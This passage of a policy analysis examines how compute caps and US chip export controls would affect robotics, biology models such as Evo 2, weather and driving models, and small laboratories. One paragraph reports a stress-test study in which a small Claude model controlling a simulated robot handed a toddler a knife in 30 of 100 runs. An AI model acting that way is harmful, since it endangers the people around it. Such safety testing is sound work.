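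This is decent evidence, though a company might also keep its chips for chatbots because chatbots make more money. Epoch AI also relied on conversations with robotics experts and on public comments, including a conference talk that compared the largest public robot datasets with the far larger text dataset used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

Robot data is slow to collect because somebody has to operate a robot to make it. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, note that the amount of data grows in proportion to human working time and can't exceed 24 hours per robot per day. The largest dataset they knew of had 2.5 million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. Online video is plentiful, but Michael explains that it doesn't include the commands a robot would need to do what the person on screen is doing. Simulators can produce commands and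 images in any quantity, but they model things like friction badly, so a robot that learned to grip in simulation may drop things in a real kitchen.

Robots can also learn more from additional demonstrations than experts expect. The roboticist in Scientific American set tasks such as inserting a key, thinking that a robot would need to sense force to do them. After enough demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras.

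Some ways around the data shortage need a lot of compute. A company that replaces human operators with simulators and video models has to train and run those models. If this approach works, robotics would be less short of data but more exposed to limits on compute.

### Scaling laws for robot models

Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall as developers add data, parameters or compute. If robot models followed a steep one for compute, developers would have good reason to train much larger models, and a cap would cost them more. Sartor and Thompson looked for such laws in 327 papers on robotics. For compute they fitted this curve:

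error rate = (F / C)^γ + E

C is training compute, F is a constant and E is the error that remains however much compute one adds. The exponent γ sets how fast errors fall. If E is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, or about 740 times as much at the median exponent of 0.105. The median exponents for data and parameters were 0.217 and 0.172, so halving the error in the same way takes about 24 times as much data or about 56 times as many parameters.

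Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves notably faster with scale than language performance does. However, the language studies measured how well a model predicts text, while the robot studies measured how often a robot fails, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The result for compute also rests on very little evidence, a single paper with training runs between 4.4 × 10^16 and 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest run took about a nine-thousandth of the compute of GR00T-N1.5's robot training. Sartor and Thompson report a much steeper exponent for pretraining than for fine-tuning, but the four pretraining results have the same average, median and range as the four results for kitchen tasks. They are almost certainly the same four results, so they do not show whether the steeper exponent comes from pretraining or from the kitchen tasks.

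The findings on data are based on more evidence, with 131 fitted curves. Going by the average exponents, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data on tasks like those in the training data and nearly 90 times as much on unfamiliar tasks. This supports the view that data is the tighter constraint, at least for robots that have to work in unfamiliar places.

### Robot training since July 2025

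Epoch AI's dataset ends just before the robotics company Generalist AI began training on far more data. Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 model, from November 2025, on over 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, about ten times more than any earlier robot training set, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Generalist AI found that performance jumped once its models passed 7 billion parameters and then improved predictably with more data and compute. Its successor to GEN-0, GEN-1, released in April 2026, averaged a 99% success rate across several dexterous tasks, up from 64% for GEN-0.

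That is a 36-fold fall in errors within five months. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent for data, a fall that large would have required about 15 million times as much data, which Generalist AI obviously did not collect. Either something besides data caused most of the improvement, or curves from small studies don't apply to models of this size. Those curves are weak evidence about what robot developers could do with more compute.

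Paying people to record more data can relieve the shortage. A thousand people recording for eight hours a day would produce the 270,000 hours in about 34 working days.

Nobody seems to have published a FLOP estimate for GEN-0 or any other robot training run since July 2025. A rough one is possible. Chiam and colleagues write that robot hardware compresses each camera frame to somewhere between tens and a few hundred tokens. Suppose the recordings come to 1,000 tokens per second in all, and a model with 7 billion parameters goes through them once:

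6 × 7 × 10^9 × 1,000 × 270,000 × 3,600 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

Ten passes would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the model would need about 250 passes to reach 10^25. The number of tokens could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and the estimate leaves out upstream compute. Even so, robot training on this scale probably exceeds the MIRI draft's approval level, and perhaps its post-training cap, but stays well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

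### Computing on board the robot

Robot models are small partly because they have to react quickly. Chiam and colleagues put most of the leading ones at 5 to 14 billion parameters, whereas the largest language models have trillions. A language model's answer can still be useful if it takes a minute, but a robot catching a falling glass has to decide how to move before the glass lands.

Power also limits the computers that robots can carry. A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, and one of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, so the chip alone would drain the battery in about an hour and a half. Robots instead carry weaker computers such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which has about a tenth of the computing power of a Blackwell B200. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a CSET guide for policymakers, writes that ordinary chips have more than enough compute for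 most current robots. This is compatible with Chiam and colleagues' finding that some of the newest general-purpose robot models need too much compute for a Thor.

Training a small model can still take a lot of compute. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number used in one of the Commission's examples, would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the MIRI cap. Robot developers stay far below the cap because their models are small and they train them on little robot data.

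Robotics developers may not keep their models small, since many are moving the planning layer off the robot. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on an H100 in a separate computer, and Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to run fast enough for one robot. Chiam and colleagues sped up DreamZero and ran it for seven robots on one B300, a newer Blackwell chip. At that rate, a server with eight B300s could serve 56 robots, but it would have to be near them to keep delays short.

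Such a server would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. A B300 does a little over twice as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the server's eight B300s are equivalent to about 18 H100s. A factory that ran its robots this way would need monitoring, though limits on training compute would not affect it. Export rules could also stop it from buying the server.

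### Weak dependence now, perhaps strong later

Whether a limit on frontier models would slow robotics depends on how much robot developers gain from each new frontier model. In August 2026 Michael argued that they gained little. The vision-language model inside a vision-language-action model (VLA) mainly has to parse instructions and identify objects, and small open models already do this well enough. A better vision-language model may recognise more kinds of cup, but it won't necessarily improve the robot's grip. New frontier models therefore seldom led to better robots, and robotics companies concentrated on scaling up their own models with their own data.

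By that account, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have had little effect on robotics. Training π0, including its vision-language model, took only 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

Michael thought the connection could become much stronger in two ways. Frontier models might get good and fast enough to control robots, probably by making the larger decisions and leaving each movement to a VLA. Or they might help researchers train better robot models, for instance by building realistic simulators or inferring robot commands from existing video. Either could bypass the slow collection of robot data, and progress might be much faster than past trends suggest.

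Michael also gave reasons for doubt. Robots might need more real-world data, however capable the models that help train them. Coding agents had already sped up work in many fields without dramatically speeding up robotics. Ordinary VLA training might also reach human-level skill first, in which case help from frontier models would hardly matter.

### Language models as robot controllers

Within weeks of Michael's essay, language models started controlling robots well. Anthropic had found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, though they could do real tasks while supervising a controller already trained for that robot.

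*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., September 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated manipulation tasks. Astra used camera images to choose where each hand should go, and simple software without any learned skills calculated the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials. The best of 40 dedicated robot models on the public leaderboard scored 19.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 scored under 1%.

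Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It did well on tasks that need understanding, such as arranging digits into the largest possible number, where it succeeded 60% of the time and no robot model reached 5%. On precision tasks it averaged 4%, against 20% for the best robot model. When building a tower, it sometimes knocked over blocks already in place. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models, but not the robot models, written descriptions of each task and its scoring.

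A month later, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a group signing as the Joint Research Team, reported that Astra scored 81.9% on RoboDojo. The team let it study example recordings beforehand and gave it up to ten times the usual number of steps, so that it could notice mistakes and try again. Mistakes were harder to recover from on real robots, since a robot that has dropped a plate can't retry. The team also had Astra review and correct the movements that π0.5 proposed, which worked substantially better than Astra alone but used many more tokens.

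Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra never failed on the toy piano or the abacus. But no model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes got into the dishwasher in 90 attempts.

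Language models are slow and expensive robot controllers. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the benchmarking company Playground, now gives language models the top two places in its ranking, but on the hardest tasks with real robots, the best one finished only one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. The costs could fall quickly. The leading controller's odds of outscoring π0, Playground's measure of progress, have doubled about every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before.

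Language models can also misread what is happening around the robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in everyday situations designed to bring out failures. The models behaved well when the situations were presented as text, but in simulation Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. This supports Frazier and Reddie's point about small models in sensitive settings.

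### What a limit would now cost robotics

Michael's description of weak dependence is already out of date for some of the field. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is very likely above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US state laws, since Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 in 2025. A robotics group that uses Astra trains nothing and has no duties under those laws, but it would lose out if a cap or a pause stopped OpenAI from training a successor.

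How much robotics would lose under a cap on new pretraining depends partly on how GPT-6.2 Astra became good at controlling robots. Playground found that a language model's coding ability usually predicts how well it controls robots. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 do far better than their coding scores suggest, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does not. Playground suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic fine-tuned their models for robots. If so, developers might be able to keep improving robot control for some time by fine-tuning the large models they already have, and a cap would hurt robotics less than the recent results suggest.

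Dedicated robot models also remain better at the physical part of the work. *VICTR* (2026), which presents a robot-specific model, also tested Astra on a two-armed robot. Astra wrote a program to send positions to the arms 30 times a second, then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time and checked the cameras after each. The paper judges Astra a capable planner but finds that robot-specific models still carried out the movements better. It suggests distilling frontier models, which means training smaller models on their outputs, so that the smaller models can run near the robot. A robot model made that way could have few parameters and need little training compute of its own, but it would still depend on a frontier model for much of its ability.

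Google DeepMind already divides the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's most capable VLA in November 2026. Google tested it with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), gives a success rate of 96% but says Google did not disclose the number of trials or the speed. A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

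If Google could not train larger general-purpose models, it could still collect more recordings of robots handling brackets and bins, and the vision-language-action model (VLA) would probably keep improving at those jobs. Progress would slow more for robots that have to plan unfamiliar tasks in kitchens they haven't seen before, because general-purpose models have recently helped most with that kind of planning.

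## Biology, vision and other fields

Biology models come closer to the compute limits than models in almost any other field outside language. The largest with a published estimate, Evo 2, used more than twice the compute that the MIRI draft treaty would allow, but less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Weather and driving models with published figures are much smaller. Whether a rule covers the largest scientific models depends on its FLOP threshold and on how it defines a model.

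### Protein and genome models

A protein is a chain of amino acids and a genome is a long string of four DNA letters, so developers can train a network on either much as they would on text. The network learns which sequences occur in nature. Researchers use it to judge whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, or to design proteins that don't exist yet.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. It has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, nearly all of them single DNA letters:

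6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues give that estimate, alongside figures for other models, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that the training used 2,000 H100s, which would need about a month at 40% utilisation.

| Model | Subject | Training compute (FLOP) |
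|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 |
| ESMC 6B | Proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| AlphaFold | Protein structures | about 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The AlphaFold figure is the roughest. It comes from Asimov Press, which says Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold but doesn't say which version of AlphaFold. Biohub's *ESM3* gives the developers' own figure for ESM3, just over 10^24 FLOP. That is barely above the MIRI cap, and 7% less training compute would have put ESM3 under it.

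AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which is a narrower task than modelling proteins in general. Epoch AI finds that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised models such as AlphaFold. But a specialised model can be built on another model that took a lot of compute to train. In May 2026 Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, released a structure predictor called ESMFold2, which Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes as matching or beating AlphaFold 3. Its developers trained it on top of ESMC 6B, whose parameters they left unchanged. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* puts that model's training compute at 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting both stages, ESMFold2 therefore took at least 16 times as much compute to train as AlphaFold.

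xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese model, was trained on 768 A100s from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have done about 1.35 × 10^24 operations. The model's estimated training compute is less than half that, so the chips either ran at about 18% of their top speed or were idle for much of the time. An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates would have put the model above the MIRI cap.

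Most biology models are much smaller than these. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* plotted 46 models, and only a little over a dozen came within a factor of ten of 10^23 FLOP. The rest were below 10^22 FLOP, where even the MIRI draft would impose no requirements.

### The biological threshold of 2023

For 15 months, the United States had a reporting rule with a lower compute threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer used "primarily biological sequence data". Companies had to tell the government about their development plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of tests that tried to elicit dangerous behaviour.

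The clause gives no reason for the thousandfold difference. A likely reason is that the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed biology altogether, because the largest biology model Epoch AI knew of in early 2024, xTrimoPGLM, had used about 1/170 of that amount. A model also doesn't have to be good at conversation to help somebody redesign a virus, and the order treated biological data, especially data on pathogens, as a security matter.

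Few developers exceeded even the lower figure. xTrimoPGLM's training compute was six times that figure, but the model came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, and an American reporting rule would hardly have applied to them. ESM3 later reached 10 times the figure, and Evo 2 reached 22 times.

The biology clause applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left a gap. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model whose training used over 10^23 operations and included protein data. Most of its data was text, so it probably fell outside the clause. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens. The roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases, at about 300 amino acids each, would make up only a fifth of that, so its developer could have included them all without having to report the model.

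Compute was also a doubtful indicator of which biology models were dangerous. Arc and its partners left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when they trained Evo 2. When they tested it on proteins from human viruses, its output was close to random. So the largest model in the field, as released, is nearly useless for the purpose that most worries people. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on particular tasks might undo this, which could take very little compute. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological foundation models on specific tasks, and that the large models have particular trouble predicting the effects of viral mutations.

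Developers of the largest biology models are already the most likely to take precautions. In *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards such as filtered data or restricted access in fewer than 3% of over 360 biology models, and the most capable models were more likely to have them. A reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP would therefore have drawn reports mainly from developers who already had safeguards, and none from the many small projects without them. It might still have been useful, because voluntary precautions can lapse and the government would have known who was training the largest models.

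### What replaced it

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*), and Arc released Evo 2 the next month. No American law or major federal bill since then seems to have restored a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

The state laws apply at 10^26 FLOP and only to foundation models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took the same approach in a draft federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving people help with biological weapons that they couldn't find publicly. But a developer has to consider that risk only if it has trained a foundation model above 10^26 FLOP and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Obernolte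 and Trahan have since introduced one part of the draft as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses training compute alone to decide which systems it covers. Developers would have to submit any system trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A genome model would be covered only if it used 44 times as much training compute as Evo 2.

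A 2025 executive order renewed the provision of Biden's order that required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. In November 2026 the White House set out a national policy requiring those suppliers to be certified. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on people who build biological models. A separate policy from July 2026 restricts dangerous laboratory work on pathogens but doesn't prohibit purely computational research, unless it involves a country or other party that the government considers a security concern.

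American policy on biological risk has thus shifted its focus from AI models to laboratory work. A group that trains a protein model today faces no federal compute threshold, but it may have to order the DNA for testing its designs from a certified supplier.

### Images, weather, driving and safety research

Image generators can take fairly little compute to train. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular open model from 2022, reported using 150,000 A100-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the EU's lower figure.

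Video models take more compute to train than image models, because a few seconds of video contain over a hundred images that have to be consistent with each other. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, includes three video generators. None of the other fields in this section has a model known to be above that threshold. University groups that study video usually adapt a released model or train a small one.

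The best-known AI weather models took far less compute to train. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which beat Europe's leading conventional forecast on most measures in 2023, was trained for about four weeks on 32 Google TPU v4 chips. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly below the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. The European Commission's hypothetical example of a 10^24 FLOP weather model would use over a hundred times as much compute as GraphCast.

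There is no good current figure for the compute used to train self-driving models, and neither Tesla nor Waymo seems to publish one. Tesla once stated that a full build of its driver-assistance software involved 48 networks and took 70,000 GPU-hours. Even if all the GPUs were A100s, the total would be only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Tesla has since bought tens of thousands of H100s, and a month-long training run on 10,000 of them would exceed 10^25 FLOP. A large driving model might escape even the strictest proposal, because the MIRI draft makes an exception for self-driving cars.

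Research on AI safety has no overall estimate either, partly because much of it involves testing finished models, which takes compute but no training. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, sometimes involves a fair amount of training. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a model's internal signals into features a person can recognise. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders released in 2024, took over a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3, or roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That averages less than 2 × 10^20 FLOP per autoencoder.

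Biologists use the same tool. Working with the interpretability company Goodfire, the Evo 2 team found features that mark exons and introns (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when it makes a protein). The team used them to annotate the genome of a woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. For this work, the team analyzed the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 6.5 billion parameters and took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would have required approval for that training run but not prohibited it.

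### Amount of compute or generality

A rule that counts only FLOP treats a genome model like a chatbot of the same size. Most current rules add a condition about what the model can do, and for scientific models that condition can matter more than the number. Evo 2 fares as follows:

| Rule or proposal | FLOP | Models in scope | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, biology clause (revoked) | 10^23 | Mainly biological data | Above the figure and in scope |
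| EU, lower figure | 10^23 | General-purpose | Above the figure, probably out of scope |
| MIRI draft, cap | 10^24 | Any, with exceptions | Prohibited without an exception |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | General-purpose | Below the figure |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | 10^26 | Any | Below the figure |
| US state laws | 10^26 | Foundation models | Below the figure |

Whether the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies to a model depends on the kind of output it produces. The Commission's guidelines cover models that generate language, as well as those that generate images or video from text. Three months before the guidelines came out, Kumar and Manning had written that it was unclear whether models such as OpenAI's Sora would count. A text-to-video model above the threshold is now presumed to be in scope, while a driving model that produces steering commands is not.

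Evo 2 produces strings of DNA letters. Brixi and colleagues call it a language model, but by "language" the Commission almost certainly means human language. Evo 2 is broader than the Commission's examples of out-of-scope models, such as those for chess and weather, because it can score mutations, locate genes and write whole genomes. Somebody could argue that this is general enough for the Act's underlying definition, which requires a model to be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks, but the argument would probably fail because all of those tasks are in biology. The answer makes little practical difference at present, since Arc has released the model openly and would only have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

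The consequences would be much greater under the MIRI draft. Evo 2's developers would have needed an exception for a specific application, but they describe the model as "emphasizing generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization". An official might accept that genomics is narrow enough. But the developers also invented new algorithms to train the model efficiently on very long sequences, and the draft treats new algorithms as a concern.

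Other proposed caps would not restrict Evo 2. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute limits. Apart from the MIRI draft's, the caps are 10^25 FLOP in one proposal and 10^27 in two. The two proposals with the 10^27 cap also call for licensing or monitoring above a certain processing speed, 10^17 FLOP per second in one and 10^18 in the other. The 2,000 H100s that trained Evo 2 have a combined top speed of about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If the speed limits apply to whole training clusters, both proposals would have required oversight of the hardware, even though the model was well below their compute caps.

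A rule that covers only general-purpose models exempts most scientific models, but it would also exempt a narrow model built to design pathogens. Biden's order addressed this by adding a second compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues for duties that depend on a model's capabilities instead. The Trump administration took a similar approach to general-purpose models in June 2026, ordering agencies to develop classified tests to determine which are "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The drawback is that nobody can test a model until it is built, whereas its developer can calculate its training FLOP in advance.

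The US definitions of a foundation model will start to matter for biology if the field's models keep growing. Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that the training compute of biology models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Its later analysis, which covered far more models, found that most of that growth came before mid-2021. Since then, compute for the largest protein and DNA language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 6. If growth continues at that rate from Evo 2, the largest models will reach 10^26 FLOP around the beginning of 2028, or between 2027 and 2030 given the range.

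Biologists may run short of useful data before then. Evo 2 trained on about as many DNA letters as its curated dataset held. Brixi and colleagues found that adding long stretches of raw genome from complex organisms made the model worse at practical tasks. Most of these stretches contain no genes.

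## How controls reach smaller projects through chips and released models

Chip controls mainly leave small projects short of hardware, while training caps deprive them of base models to build on. A chip control can do both if it slows a company that gives its models away. So far, the clearest effects are on Chinese companies near the frontier. There is much less evidence on small laboratories, but the wording of the rules gives a fair idea of which ones could be affected.

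### Chips, buyers and places

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. An A100 has a TPP of just under 5,000. A chip's TPP is the same whether the buyer wants to train a chatbot or simulate a robot arm.

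The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued its first rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules required a licence to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower data transfer between chips, and BIS extended the controls to those a year later. Since then the main limit has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Some slower data-centre chips also need a licence, but most desktop graphics cards don't. The RTX 3090, a common card in university laboratories, has a TPP of less than half the limit.

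A small Chinese laboratory can legally buy desktop cards. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), about nine RTX 3090s match four A100s, a typical amount of hardware for a foundation-model paper. In practice the laboratory might need about 18, because the RTX 3090 runs at half its top speed when it adds results at the higher precision most training uses. Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. An RTX 3090 holds 24 gigabytes and an A100 up to 80. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so it runs on one RTX 3090, but fine-tuning all of it by the usual method takes over 100 gigabytes. Researchers can split the work across many cards or use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A chip control could therefore push them towards lighter methods without stopping their work.

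The licence requirement depends on the buyer as well as the chip. It covers organisations headquartered in any country under a US arms embargo, including China, Lebanon and Iraq, so a university in Beirut that wants one H100 is under the same rule as a Chinese AI company. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement also applies to these organisations' foreign subsidiaries, wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

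In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered advanced chips and the parameters of unreleased models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). BIS claimed that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called this "simply incorrect" because the rule covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, "regardless of use case or cluster size". The complaint was only partly fair, because the rule let buyers in most countries order up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, more than almost any university would want. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

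Controls on China then loosened for a while. Since January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have judged applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The chips include Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think-tank brief, estimates that the rule could allow about 890,000 H200s into China.

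Small buyers may get little from this. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment, the customer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant to list remote users from China and several other countries. An importer of 10,000 chips can spread the cost across its order, but a biology department that wants eight would probably have to find a reseller.

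### Renting chips abroad

For years the controls covered owning chips but not renting them. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't import H100s could therefore rent remote access to H100s in Malaysia.

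The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that route on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced US chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to organisations from China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million at one data centre or several linked ones.

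That is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap, and about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Renters can therefore stay under a size limit, an option buyers in China don't have. A Chinese robotics group that rents 16 H100s uses about 2% of that limit.

This assumes that each customer counts separately. Wiley describes computing power that goes to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate for "companies". Morrison Foerster also suggests that the industry send BIS comments on how to calculate the total. If all of a data centre's Chinese customers count together, 50 groups with 16 H100s each would put it over the threshold, and the operator would have to apply for a licence or turn some away.

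Operators may drop small Chinese customers anyway. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had begun restricting overseas rentals before the rule came out, and that its partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. A provider that has to reduce its Chinese business has little reason to keep the accounts that pay least. Downing adds that the Nvidia cards China can still legally buy were running short, so desktop cards may be a less reliable fallback than they appear from the rules alone.

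BIS exempted the use of the chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because it thinks these systems pose less of a threat. Its summary lists no similar exemption for medicine or robotics. A regulator can evidently exempt particular uses from a chip control, but somebody at the data centre then has to check what customers run.

The rule also affects people with no connection to China. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. As a result, a large American cloud company can get these chips for a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean university can get them for one server.

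Robotics researchers also can't rent distant chips instead of owning them as easily as language researchers can, because a robot that relies on a server needs that server nearby.

### Who runs short in China

The best evidence concerns large developers. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. That interval could double to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but the new rule could delay it until 2027.

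These are anonymous forecasts made within days of the rule, and chips are only one factor. One source said that GLM-5.5 was late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing other developers from distilling their models. So at least one company with far more compute than any university also depends on models that others trained.

Military buyers are harder to study, but some of their requests are public. For *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and found hundreds of requests for advanced American chips from 2023 to 2026. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model how objects appear to infrared and electromagnetic sensors. In July 2024, a unit asked for time on a supercomputer whose supplier could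 provide V100s or A100s. The documents record what units asked for, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell how many American chips the military uses.

The order for 16 H100s is the strongest argument I know for strict chip controls on small buyers.

A military order for chips may be the same size as one from a well-equipped university group, so an exporter who saw only the quantity couldn't tell them apart. IAPS argues that nobody outside China can check who uses a chip once it has arrived there. A government that wants to stop the military order therefore has to refuse or investigate the academic one as well.

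The same request illustrates how little chip controls do about released models. The laboratory wanted to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, both of which anyone can download. DeepSeek-70B is almost certainly a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own larger model.

Publication counts are only weak evidence of how the chip controls affect universities. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* ranks Tsinghua University in Beijing third by number of foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024, behind Google and Microsoft. The controls did not stop Chinese academics from publishing on the subject.

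But the count can't show what the groups would have studied with better chips. They could keep using A100s bought before October 2022, and could rent newer chips abroad throughout the period. A proper test would compare changes in research topics at Chinese universities with those at similar universities elsewhere. It would have to run past November 2026 to include the rental rule. Robotics would need a separate comparison.

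### Limits on the total supply

A government could also limit the total number of AI chips, or the data centres that hold them. Such a limit would affect many users besides the companies that train frontier models, because those companies don't use most of the chips.

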